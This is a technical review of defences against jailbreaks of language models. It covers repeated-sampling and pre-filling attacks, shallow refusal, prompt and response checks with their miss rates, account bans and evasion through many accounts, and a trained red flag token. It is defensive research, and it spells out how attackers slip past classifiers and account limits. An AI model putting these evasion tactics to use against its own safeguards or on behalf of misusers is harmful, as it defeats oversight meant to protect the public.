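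But a separate check isn't necessarily accurate. At temperature 1, SelfDefend failed on more requests than SAGE on Gemma and Qwen, and the third defence failed on 97 of 100 on Qwen. An attacker can also still get past a separate check on the prompt by varying the prompt. Against ordinary best-of-N on Llama-3.1-8B, SAGE failed on 3 requests and Llama Guard 3 failed on 16. The researchers suggest using both types together but haven't tested the combination. They also didn't measure how much delay or computing power a separate check adds, or how many requests it wrongly refuses.

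The counts also include some fairly mild failures. In an earlier round of the experiment, SAGE failed on 67 requests on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 24 of them produced a response with specific, usable details.

### Refusal as an early decision

A model's ordinary refusals have the same weakness as SAGE, because whether the model refuses depends on which tokens it samples. This is why Larsen saw verdicts on the same prompt change from run to run.

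Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed that this decision mostly happens in the first few tokens. They compared models before and after safety training, using 330 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers. At each position in the answer, they measured how much the two models' next-token probabilities differed. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Safety training had made the models unlikely to begin a harmful answer but had barely changed how they would continue one.

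The probability of a harmful response is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Training can therefore make harmful responses rare by making only their openings less likely. Suppose it cuts the chance of a compliant opening from 80% to 1%, while the chance of continuing harmfully after such an opening stays at 90%. A single sampled response is then harmful 0.9% of the time, but an attacker who samples 300 has a 93% chance of getting at least one harmful response. The researchers name repeated random sampling as one of the attacks that this shallow refusal makes possible.

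Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but when researchers forced its responses to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate dropped to 2.1%. Such a model can already continue a refusal, so safety training can get good results just by teaching it to start one. When the researchers gave the safety-trained version the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42% of the time.

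Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People rarely write examples in which someone starts giving dangerous instructions and then refuses. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises the model's own responses, and once the model almost always starts with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that could be penalised.

Qi and colleagues therefore wrote such examples themselves. They further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, the model had to refuse straight after the request, and otherwise after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. After this training, the success rate of an attack that samples responses under many decoding settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on one set of requests and from 84.3% to 1.0% on another, with only a slight loss in general usefulness.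 This is good evidence that shallow refusal was a large part of why repeated sampling worked on that model. It also shows that providers can reduce the problem through training.

### What later work found

Training concentrates on the early tokens of a refusal because, once the refusal has begun, the model can already predict much of the rest. In standard training, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives that token. A token at 10% therefore gets a push 90 times as large as a token at 99%, and the model learns little from the later tokens. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* for models that are almost certain of every later token. The real models they measured gave those tokens probabilities of around 50%, so the result describes a tendency.

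They also found that a model can start producing harmful text long after it has begun to refuse. When they inserted a short harmful fragment into the middle of a refusal, the model often continued from the fragment. Inserting text this way requires control over the response, which many hosted services don't allow, but the result means that a safe opening doesn't guarantee a safe response.

Deeper training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) forced models to start with harmful text of various lengths. After a 500-token harmful opening, an ordinary Gemma-2-9B refused to continue at most 1.3% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while a version trained with Qi and colleagues' method refused 47–61% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model at the time, refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token harmful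 opening. Later training methods have extended the effect further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduced harder examples in stages and suppressed harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. But in *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B with standard fine-tuning still gave harmful responses about 43% of the time when it was forced to begin with agreement.

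The part of a response that matters most for refusal may extend somewhat beyond the first few tokens. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) forced a small Qwen model to open with an agreeable phrase, then tried to restore refusal by adding an internal signal associated with harm. Adding the signal throughout the first half of a short response restored refusal in 42% of cases, compared with 9% for the opening position alone and 6% for the second half.

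Kwon also points out an advantage of prompt checks. Words the attacker forces into the response can't change the verdict on the prompt, so the check will still block an obviously harmful request. In the experiment, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt still recognised the harmful requests, even though the model now answered nearly all of them. The classifier did much worse on harmful requests worded differently from its training examples, scoring them 0.49 on average, compared with 0.97 for those with familiar wording.

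This may explain an apparent conflict with *Any-Depth Alignment*, which found that harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart at the end of the prompt but easier to separate as the response grew. Its data included disguised requests, while Kwon's requests were mostly plain. A prompt check probably works best when the purpose of the request is stated openly, and the response becomes more informative when it isn't.

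Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, decide later whether to refuse. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts to four open reasoning models. They sampled five chains of reasoning per prompt and five answers per chain. Answers that shared a chain of reasoning agreed much more often than answers that only shared a prompt. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning almost completely determined whether the model refused.

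The reasoning therefore works much like SAGE's self-assessment, in that the model samples a new verdict on every attempt. In one of the smaller models, the first sentence of the reasoning sometimes settled the outcome, and two openings with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite decisions. A decision to refuse can also weaken before the answer begins. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that poorly aligned reasoning models had a strong internal tendency to refuse during their reasoning but lost it in the last few tokens, while well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

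### Reading each prompt several times

*Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favour of prompt checks. In its method, DATDP, a separate evaluator model reads each prompt before it reaches the main model. The evaluator looks for dangerous requests and for attempts to trick the model, explains its reasoning, and ends with "yes" or "no". Claude 3.5 Sonnet does this 5 times per prompt when used as the evaluator, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B does it 25 times. Each "yes" adds 2 points and each "no" subtracts 1, and the system blocks the prompt if the total is positive.

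A prompt is blocked if the evaluator judges it harmful in more than a third of its readings (at least 2 out of 5, or 9 out of 25). Repeated readings make the verdict depend much less on chance. If the evaluator has a 60% chance of judging a prompt harmful on each reading, a single reading lets it through 40% of the time, but 25 readings let it through only about 0.4% of the time. Repetition can't help when the evaluator consistently misreads a prompt. For example, Claude gave five "no" verdicts to one scrambled request for racist abuse.

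The researchers tested DATDP on 1,045 prompts that Hughes and colleagues had published as successful best-of-N jailbreaks, and the Llama and Claude evaluators each blocked all of them. They then ran best-of-N themselves against Llama 3 8B, with 5,000 variations of each of 159 requests, and 26,946 of the 795,000 prompts succeeded. In a random sample of 1,000 successful prompts, the Llama evaluator blocked 99.8% and the Claude evaluator 99.9%. The Llama evaluator was the same small model that had answered these prompts, but it flagged nearly all of them as harmful when its only task was to judge them.

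However, the attack had never run against DATDP. Both sets contained prompts that had succeeded against models without the evaluator. The results measure how often DATDP blocks a typical successful prompt, but a real attacker would keep sampling until a prompt got past both the evaluator and the model. If the Llama evaluator misses 0.2% of successful prompts, about 54 of the 26,946 would have got past it, or roughly one in every 15,000 attempts. That estimate is based on just two misses, and the 54 prompts might involve only a few of the 159 requests.

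Armstrong and colleagues expect their method to make best-of-N about 500 times harder without changing the exponent of its power law. If so, 10,000 attempts against a protected model would be as effective as 20 against an unprotected one. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the curve from the original best-of-N experiments gives a success rate of about 25% at 20 attempts, while Hughes and colleagues measured 78% at 10,000. The method would therefore be a large improvement, but it wouldn't stop a persistent attacker.

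The true protection could be better or worse than this. The researchers argue that a successful prompt must be clear enough for the main model to understand but obscure enough for the evaluator to miss, and that few prompts may be both. The prompts that got through mostly asked for things like slanted political articles, so the evaluator might never miss the most dangerous requests. But random scrambling looks suspicious, and the evaluator has instructions to look for tricks, so a less obvious disguise might pass more often. SelfDefend, which also uses a separate model to judge the prompt, let through about 20 in 100 requests that used the fixed disguise.

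Out of 250 normal prompts, the Claude evaluator blocked none and the Llama evaluator blocked one, a question about meeting women. With so few prompts, the false alarm rates could actually be as high as 1.5% and 2.2%. These are similar to the rates in *GuardrailAgent* (2026), where existing detectors flagged 0.1% to 2.2% of a different set of harmless prompts.

XSTest is a harder test than ordinary prompts, though, because it includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak defences, found that a filter called Prompt Guard stopped every attack but also blocked all of these harmless questions. In the *GuardrailAgent* test, a filter of the same name had a false alarm rate of only 0.6%, so the choice of harmless prompts can greatly change the measured rate. DATDP's 250 prompts don't show how it would treat a nurse asking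 about overdoses or a novelist writing about fraud.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the Llama evaluator on responses instead of prompts. It blocked 760 of the 1,000 responses to the successful prompts in their sample, far fewer than when it read the prompts. They suggest that it may have judged some responses less harshly than the program that had labelled them harmful. But it blocked the responses to all three prompts that one of the two prompt evaluators had missed.

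## How much protection does checking every response add?

A check on the response makes a new decision for every draw. Getting one prompt past a filter is no longer enough, because each harmful response must also get past the check. If a draw is harmful with probability p, and the check misses a harmful response with probability m, each attempt succeeds with probability pm, and

P(success within N attempts) = 1 − (1 − pm)^N

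The check therefore multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by about 1/m. Suppose p and m are both 2%. Without the check, the attacker has a 50% chance of success after about 34 draws. With it, reaching the same chance takes about 1,730 draws, but an attacker who makes 10,000 draws would still succeed 98% of the time. To keep that chance below 1% over 10,000 draws, the provider would need a miss rate of about 0.00005, or one harmful response in 20,000.

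The factor of 1/m doesn't depend on p, but a better jailbreak still helps the attacker. If it raises p from 2% to 50%, the attacker needs 69 draws instead of 1,730 for an even chance of success against the same check. Halving p through refusal training helps as much as halving m. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results by number of attempts, counting the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. Those tests leave out the classifiers that protect the released product, so the results reflect only p. A provider could estimate pm directly with the method of Feng and colleagues, which treats everything from the prompt to the final verdict as a single trial.

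A check with a high miss rate barely slows a persistent attacker. Armstrong and colleagues' evaluator let through 24% of the responses to successful jailbreak prompts. If all of those were harmful, an attacker would need only about four times as many attempts. Zhang and colleagues measured a weaker defence, SemanticSmooth, which has the model answer five paraphrases of each prompt, judges every answer and takes a majority vote. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the share of harmful draws from 50% to 33%, but after 100 draws per request, the attacker still succeeded on only two fewer requests out of 100. On Gemma-2-9B, it cut the number of requests on which the attacker succeeded from 97 to 54. In both cases the judge was given the original request without the attacker's disguise, which a real provider wouldn't have.

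Very low miss rates are also hard to demonstrate. If a check catches all n harmful responses in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n. By the same rule, FAR.AI's 1,000 failed combinations were compatible with a success rate of up to 0.3%. Supporting a miss rate of 0.00005 would take about 60,000 independent harmful responses without a miss. Xhonneux and colleagues sampled up to 16 responses to each of 159 harmful requests and found that the red flag token gave a nearly perfect defence on three open models. But they stopped sampling as soon as the model gave a harmful response, so they tested the check on at most one harmful response per request. Even if it caught 159 out of 159, its true miss rate could be as high as about 1.9%.

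### Misses that repeat

The formula assumes that every harmful response has the same independent chance of being missed. A real classifier may be reliable on most subjects but consistently miss harmful responses on a few. The table compares two checks on 100 requests, each with a p of 2%. Both checks miss 2% of harmful responses overall, but one misses 2% on every request, while the other misses all of them on two requests and none on the other 98.

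| Draws per request | Success if misses are independent | Success if the check always misses on 2 requests in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 2.0% |

When the misses all fall on two requests, extra draws soon stop helping the attacker. However, the check does not protect those two requests at all, so the attacker still has an even chance of success after 34 draws. A provider might accept this if the requests concern slanted political articles, but not if they concern weapons. Most real checks probably lie between these extremes, with m varying from request to request much as p does in the Beta model.

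The 2% ceiling also depends on the attacker keeping to a fixed list of requests. An attacker can ask for the same information in many ways, and some wordings will lead to responses that the check misses. Suppose it always misses the responses to 2% of possible wordings and catches all the others. As with a prompt check, an attacker who repeats one wording has at most a 2% chance of success, while one who changes the wording on every attempt gets back to the 98% success rate at 10,000 draws.

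A wording that the check misses helps an attacker more if it also works for other requests. If misses are independent, an attacker who needs 20 harmful answers must make 2,500 draws on average for each, or 50,000 in total. With a reusable wording, the first answer takes 2,500 draws and the other 19 take about 50 each, for a total of roughly 3,450. The check also stops raising flags once the attacker has found the wording, so the provider has to notice the search while it is under way.

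### Combining checks

A second check helps to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. If either check, A or B, can block a response, their combined miss rate is

m(A) × (chance that B misses a response that A has missed)

Suppose check A misses 2% of harmful responses and check B misses 5%. If their errors are independent, the combined miss rate is 0.1%. With p at 2%, the attacker would then need about 34,700 draws for a 50% chance of success, and would have an 18% chance within 10,000 draws. If B misses everything that A misses, the combined miss rate stays at 2%, and B adds only computation and false alarms. Two checks that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless responses could together flag up to 0.2%.

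Adding a second check can let more harmful responses through if a provider blocks a response only when both checks flag it. OpenAI does this in some higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra. A classifier monitors the model's internal activations and can pause the stream, and a separate check then determines whether the response continues. This reduces false alarms, but a harmful response gets past the pair if either check misses it. If each check independently missed 2% of harmful responses, the pair would miss about 4%. OpenAI also runs other monitors that could still catch these responses.

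Checks trained on the same examples are likely to miss the same harmful content. OpenAI therefore trains Astra's refusals on biological topics separately from its classifiers. Combining different kinds of check may also help. Cunningham and colleagues combined a small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations. This combination got better results than a group of separate classifiers that used more compute.

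Separate tests of two defences only partly show how well they would work together. Zhang and colleagues found that when the attacker disguised each request and varied its wording, SAGE failed on 74 of 100 requests and Llama Guard 3 on 57. Both must have failed on at least 31 of the same requests. But an attacker facing the two together would have to get past both in the same attempt, so the combination might fail on fewer than 31.

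### Whole responses and single tokens

Xhonneux and colleagues argue that the red flag token resists sampling better than a prompt check because it checks each generated answer. The same argument applies to a classifier that waits for the complete response. The formula doesn't depend on when the check runs, so an attempt still succeeds with probability pm if the provider holds back every response until the check has finished.

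Per-token checking matters when the provider streams its text, because the user has already received the whole response by the time a finished-response check runs, so m is effectively 1 however accurate the classifier is. If an 800-token response turns harmful at token 150 and a per-token check flags it at token 180, the user has received 30 harmful tokens.

Whether those 30 tokens matter depends on what they contain. A flag at token 780 would almost certainly come too late, so the miss rate of a per-token check should include late detections as well as responses it never flags. Complete text is also somewhat easier to judge, so a provider willing to make users wait could get similar or slightly better resistance to sampling-based jailbreaks by checking each response only once it is complete.

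The provider can also delay responses only for suspicious users. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Safety checks*, the company may delay a response for additional checks if the user seems to be breaking its rules. If the response fails, the user receives none of it. Other users can still receive text as the model writes it.

### Flags as evidence

Each harmful response that the check catches is also evidence about the account that prompted it. A check with miss rate m catches an average of (1 − m)/m harmful responses before it misses one, or 49 if m is 2%. This gives the provider time to act. A check that runs only on finished responses can also provide this evidence, even if it flags a streamed response too late to stop it.

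If the provider closes an account at its fifth flag, the attacker's chance of getting a harmful answer past the check is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%, the probability that the check misses at least one of the first five harmful responses. Additional draws can't raise this chance, because the account closes after five catches however rarely the model complies. An attacker who needs two harmful answers has a 0.6% chance of getting both before the fifth flag.

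OpenAI relies on similar reasoning for biological and chemical weapons. It is less concerned about one response getting past one safeguard because it expects an attacker to need repeated help, tailored to problems at several stages. This reasoning is weaker when the check misses the same wording every time, since an attacker who already knows that wording could collect every answer without being flagged. Closing accounts also does little to prevent harm when a single response is enough to cause it.

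Honest users collect flags too. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, someone who receives 5,000 harmless responses will have about five flags, so the provider needs to count flags over a limited period. An attacker with a p of 2% would collect about five flags in 250 attempts. An honest user would have roughly a 1 in 150,000 chance of collecting that many in 250 responses. This assumes that false alarms are independent, which they aren't for a virologist or a security researcher whose daily work resembles misuse. OpenAI describes account-level enforcement as "a coarse tool" and offers special access programmes to vetted researchers.

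Flags can also help the provider improve its safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a hypothetical developer that adds newly detected jailbreaks to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours. The check already catches the responses it flags, so training on them may lower p more than it lowers m. The developer also pays people to report jailbreaks, which could reveal some that the checks miss.

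### Action against accounts

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks* page for GPT-5, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests receives errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. An automated attacker could make 10,000 attempts in much less time, so the errors and delayed responses matter more against sampling than the eventual ban.

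Many organisations build products on OpenAI's models, so one account may carry requests from thousands of people. An organisation can attach a code to each request that identifies the end user without naming them, which lets OpenAI block that user alone. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation that doesn't supply these codes may temporarily lose all access because of suspicious cybersecurity activity. If it does supply them, OpenAI can restrict the individual user after warnings and a human review.

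Some measures leave the account open but make later attempts less likely to succeed. According to an OpenAI help page about GPT-5.6, many recent requests that look risky can trigger temporary extra checks on every request from an account, including requests on unrelated subjects. Further risky activity prolongs the checks. OpenAI can also make GPT-6 Astra refuse more borderline requests from a high-risk account. Extra checks should lower m and stricter refusals should lower p, so the success formula with fixed m and p would overstate the attacker's chances after the first few flags.

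All these measures are weaker against an attacker with many accounts. If the provider closes each account at its fifth flag, seven accounts are enough to give the attacker a slightly better than even chance of success. An attacker with 10,000 accounts could make one attempt from each, and no account would collect more than one flag.

Account networks of this size exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies wanted ordinary answers for training their own models, but a jailbreaker could use the same kind of access. They went through commercial services that resell access to Claude. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.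 When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

An attacker who spreads attempts over many accounts still triggers an average of 49 flags before the check misses a harmful response, but the provider has to recognise that the flags come from one attacker. Anthropic traced the copying through IP addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and other details of the requests. It also looks for large numbers of similar prompts targeting one narrow capability. Best-of-N produces many variations of one request, so similar methods might detect it, although an attacker who needs only a few thousand attempts would leave much less evidence than 16 million exchanges.

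Providers can also make replacement accounts harder to obtain. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that when it bans someone, it may close their other accounts and try to detect new ones. Clymer and colleagues propose identity checks at registration and a way to measure how much they help. One group of testers attacks the safeguards. The developer doesn't ban these testers, but it tells them whenever it would have and adds a time penalty to their score. A second group tries to get around the identity checks, and the developer uses their results to set the size of the penalty.

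Account bans can be compared with other safeguards by how much time they add to an attack. With a miss rate of 2% and a ban at the fifth flag, an attacker would use about ten accounts on average to get one harmful response past the check. If each account took two hours to set up, the bans would add about 20 hours of work, but an attacker who could buy accounts in bulk might spend only a few minutes.

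## How can a model be trained to flag its own harmful output?

A per-token check can only catch harm in text it can interpret. If an attacker gets a model to answer in a rarely used language, a small classifier may not be able to interpret the answer, even though the model that wrote it evidently can. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore argue for building the check into the model, so that the model's ability to recognise harm improves along with its other abilities.

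A model needs no special training to judge whether text is harmful. *LLM Self Defense* (2023) uses one language model to write a response and prompts a second to classify it as harmful or not. This check caught nearly all the harmful responses in the paper's tests, but it runs only after the response is complete, and the second model then has to generate an answer.

The red flag token lets a model judge harmfulness as it decodes. At every step, the model already computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. If one of those tokens means "this is harmful", its probability is a per-token harmfulness score that needs no extra computation. Many models have reserved tokens that ordinary text never uses. Xhonneux and colleagues, who first published the method in February 2025, gave one of these tokens that meaning.

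### The three loss terms

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral v3 and Phi-3.5, three small open models. For each harmful request in HarmBench's training set, they sampled 32 harmful responses after disabling refusals. For harmless examples, they used 5,000 samples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers.

For each harmful response to a prompt q, with tokens y₁, y₂, …, the method picks a random position i and inserts the flag just before yᵢ. Training then minimises a loss with three terms. P denotes the probabilities of the model in training, and P₀ denotes those of a frozen copy of the original model.

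The first term teaches the model to produce the flag:

L₁ = −∑ log P(flag | q, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁), summed over positions j from k to i

This is a cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the correct token a low probability. A position adds 6.9 to the loss if the flag's probability there is 0.001, but only 0.7 if it is 0.5. The minimum offset k exempts the start of the response. If k is 16 and i is 40, training raises the flag's probability at every position from 16 to 40, so the model can learn to flag the response at any of them.

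The other two terms limit how much else changes. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(P ‖ P₀) = ∑ P × log(P/P₀)

The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the original model gives two options for the next token probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the new model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.02. If the new model gives them 10% and 90%, it is about 0.8.

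The second term compares the two models on the rest of the harmful response:

L₂ = KL[P(yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁ … | q, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, flag) ‖ P₀(yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁ … | q, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)]

Only the new model has the flag in its input here, so it learns to continue as though the flag were not there. The third term compares the models on harmless prompts and answers:

L₃ = KL[P(Y | q) ‖ P₀(Y | q)]

The total loss is 3L₁ + L₂ + 8L₃. The large weight on L₃ strongly pushes the model to leave harmless text alone, although the terms have different natural sizes, so the weights don't by themselves show how much each one matters.

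Refusal training has to replace a whole harmful answer with a refusal, whereas this method adds a single token and tries to keep everything else the same. No term in the training loss raises or lowers the probability of a harmful response. A provider can therefore use the method on top of ordinary safety training, but the model will keep writing a harmful answer after flagging it, so the flag only protects people if the provider's software acts on it.

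### Where to put the flag

Xhonneux and colleagues tried training the flag only at the chosen position i, and also at all positions up to i. Training at all positions up to i worked better, but without a minimum offset, the model learns to flag a response before writing any of it, which amounts to judging the prompt. The flag's probability then also rises when the model goes on to refuse.

Flagging a refusal doesn't harm the user, who wasn't going to get an answer anyway. But it misleads a provider that counts flags against an account, because someone whose requests the model always refuses would collect flags without ever receiving anything dangerous. The offset was 16 tokens for Llama and Mistral, and Phi had none.

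They also had to choose a distribution from which to draw i. A uniform distribution makes every position in the response equally likely. They preferred a geometric one, in which each position is less likely than the one before, so most flags land early. Early flags leave fewer positions for the first loss term and more text for the second.

Half of the training steps also hid the harmful prompt and all the text before the flag from the model when the second term was computed. The model still had to match the original model's continuation, so it had to store information about the harmful text in its internal representation of the flag. The aim was to make the flag meaningful to the model as an input as well as an output.

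### Sampling the flag or reading its probability

A provider can either wait for the model to sample the trained flag like any other token, or read the flag's probability at each step and compare it with a threshold.

Suppose the flag has a probability of 0.001 at every step of a 300-token harmful response. The chance that the model samples it at least once is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%, so the provider would miss nearly three-quarters of such responses. With a threshold of 0.001, the software would catch every such response at the first token.

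Common decoding settings make sampling even less reliable. In their attack tests, Xhonneux and colleagues used top-p sampling, which at each step keeps only the most probable tokens, in this case enough to cover 90% of the probability. A flag with a probability of 0.001 would almost always be discarded. Sampling also can't check words that an attacker has written into the start of the response, because the model doesn't sample those, but the provider can still read the model's probabilities at each of those positions.

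The provider could make the model sample the flag more often by adding a constant to the flag's raw score before the software computes the probabilities. Adding 6.9 raises a probability of 0.001 to 0.5, so the model would almost certainly flag a harmful response within a few tokens. But the same constant raises a probability of 0.00001 to about 0.01. If a harmless response had that probability throughout, the model would have a 95% chance of flagging it within 300 tokens, whereas a threshold of 0.001 would never flag it. The researchers considered this adjustment but chose to read the probability instead, which was simpler and worked well.

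Thresholds as low as 0.001 can work because the original model gives an unused token almost no probability, and the third loss term keeps it near zero on harmless text. Training pushes the flag's probability on harmful text towards 1, but the researchers set thresholds of 0.001 and 0.01, which suggests that the probability stayed far below 1 for some harmful responses.

A sampled flag also has the weakness of SAGE, whose verdict is part of the sampled answer and can change from one attempt to the next. An attacker who gets the same harmful text several times may see it flagged once and passed the next time. With a threshold, the model still produces the answer and the score together, but a given text always gets the same verdict. Repeated attempts can then succeed only by producing a different harmful response that scores below the threshold.

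### Tests against attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests not used in training. They counted a defence as successful if the model refused or if the flag's probability passed the threshold at any point. Of the four attacks, the two realistic ones were pre-filling, with an agreeable opening for each request, and repeated sampling at a temperature of 0.9. The other two required access to the model's internals. One optimised the numerical form of the input directly, and the other removed the internal signal the model relies on to refuse.

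They compared the flag with three alternatives: the models' original safety training, a form of adversarial training called CAT, and a flag that always sits at the first position of the response. CAT trains the model against attacks on its numerical input.

The paper gives the success rates for these attacks only in charts. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the flag detected harm reliably under all four attacks, and the models' scores on general knowledge and science questions hardly changed. On Llama, the alternative defences also preserved those scores, which makes the comparison fairer.

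The sampling test draws at most 16 responses per request, so it is weak evidence about persistent attackers. If the model answers a harmful request 1% of the time, 16 draws have only a 15% chance of producing a harmful response, but an attacker making 1,000 attempts would almost certainly get one. If the model answers 0.1% of the time, the chance is 1.6% in 16 draws and 63% in 1,000 attempts.

Because refusals count as successes, the result also combines p, the chance that a draw is harmful, with the miss rate m. Suppose the model gave a harmful response to only 16 of the 159 requests and the flag caught all 16. The defence would have a perfect score, but the true miss rate could still be as high as 17%, in which case an attacker would need only about six times as many draws. A more useful test would collect thousands of harmful responses, including those that appear only after many draws,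 and count how many the flag missed. The actual test also repeated one prompt for each request, so it doesn't show how well the flag would work against best-of-N.

The attack that removes the refusal signal is also a weaker test than it looks, because the researchers used the same technique to produce the harmful responses in their training data. The flag had therefore been trained on text of this kind, though in response to other requests. They also report that the flag resisted PAIR, an attack in which another model rewrites the prompt. It did not defend very well against GCG, which uses the model's weights to search for a string of text that makes the model comply, but it still did considerably better than the original model.

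The researchers tested for false alarms with 159 harmless prompts, 119 from a collection of ordinary chats and 40 worded like HarmBench requests. A single false alarm in this set is a rate of 0.6%, and none at all would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.9%. A provider that wants to flag no more than 0.1% of harmless responses would need a test with several thousand prompts.

According to the abstract, the flag also "reduces correlated failures when combined with a classifier". This is plausible because the flag and the classifier learn from different data and use different models. But the attack tests didn't include a separate classifier, so they didn't measure how often the two fail together.

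### Long conversations

Each training example contained one request and one response. To see whether the flag still worked later in a conversation, Xhonneux and colleagues added a harmful request to the end of 50 harmless chats of different lengths. They measured the flag's probability throughout the response, with and without a pre-filled opening. The probability did not decline as the conversations grew, up to about 2,000 tokens. In one example, it stayed low while the model discussed a Californian environmental law and rose sharply when the conversation turned to explosives.

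Two thousand tokens is only a few pages of text, and each harmful request arrived complete in a single message. An attacker might instead spread a request over many turns, none of which looks harmful alone. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would flag its output in that case.

### Judging the prompt or the response

Xhonneux and colleagues report that a flag allowed only at the start of the response was considerably less efficient at detecting harm than one that can appear anywhere. The model computes the first position's score before writing anything, so that score can depend only on the prompt. A movable flag can also depend on the response, but its training data may have done little to encourage this.

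According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for streamed responses, nearly all the harmful responses in typical training datasets are harmful from the first token. A check can therefore score well using the prompt alone. Most of the HarmBench requests state their purpose openly, and the harmful training responses came from models that could no longer refuse, so few of those responses are likely to begin harmlessly.

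Other work confirms that much of the outcome is predictable at the start. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) forecasts whether a response will be harmful from the model's internal state at the first token alone, and reports better early forecasts than previous methods on five safety benchmarks. But a forecast at that point can only estimate the chance that a sampled response will be harmful, and can't distinguish between samples because they haven't diverged yet.

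That limitation matters most for prompts whose responses are usually harmless, such as the request for a story about a swindler. A fair test of the movable flag would need many such prompts, each paired with both harmful and harmless responses. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that a classifier trained on conventional data could tell few such harmful and harmless responses apart, and its developers added a second phase of training to correct this. The red flag token may have the same weakness because its training data was also conventional.

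### Restoring the flag after harmful fine-tuning

The movable flag did better than the fixed one when an attacker had fine-tuned the model on about 100 harmful requests and answers to remove its refusals.

The provider's answer is to keep the flag training separate from the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, stores the changes from fine-tuning as an add-on and leaves the original weights alone. For each weight matrix W, it learns two thin matrices, B and A, and uses

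W + B × A

in place of W. If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. With a rank of 128, which Xhonneux and colleagues used, B and A contain 768,000 between them. The provider can train such an add-on once, wait until the customer's fine-tuning is finished, and then add it to the customer's model. The attacker's training never sees the add-on and so can't work directly against it.

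On Llama 3.2 3B, adding the module restored much of the lost safety. The provider can also apply it twice, which doubles the change to the weights, or combine it with a similar module from adversarial training, which brought complementary benefits. The researchers conclude that the module makes the trade-off between catching more harmful responses and raising fewer false alarms much more favourable, but doesn't remove it. They show this with a set of curves, each tracing both rates as the threshold moves.

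The safety module had little effect on legitimate fine-tuning. Training Llama on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised its accuracy from 24.1% to 61.0%. Accuracy was 62.2% with the module added and 59.4% with it applied twice. These figures measure mathematical ability, so they don't show how often a customer's model would flag harmless output by mistake.

Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method around the idea that safety is harder to remove if the probabilities of the first few tokens are protected. This idea may explain the fixed flag's poor results, because ordinary fine-tuning leaves those tokens unprotected and the fixed flag can appear only at the first position. The movable flag can still appear later in the response. But the two flags were also trained differently. The fixed one used cross-entropy on the responses and had no KL terms, so position may not account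 for the whole difference in results.

### Tokens at the start or the end of a response

The fixed flag was adapted from *Refusal Tokens* (2024), by Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues. During fine-tuning, they put a "refuse" token in front of every refusal and a "respond" token in front of every other answer. The model learns to begin with one of the two tokens and then usually refuses or answers to match. The provider can make the model stricter or more lenient without retraining it, by changing the probability threshold above which it forces the refuse token. Jain and colleagues also trained five tokens for different reasons to refuse, so a provider could set a different threshold for each.

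A provider that sets a threshold on the refuse token's probability gets the same decision for the same prompt every time. But that decision comes before the response, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as a prompt check. The model also sometimes writes the refuse token and then answers anyway.

Refusal tokens indicate what the model is about to do, whereas the red flag token indicates that the text is harmful. If an attacker gets the model to comply, the respond token correctly indicates compliance but gives no warning of harm. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore expected the original version of refusal tokens to perform about as well as ordinary safety training, and changed it for their comparison.

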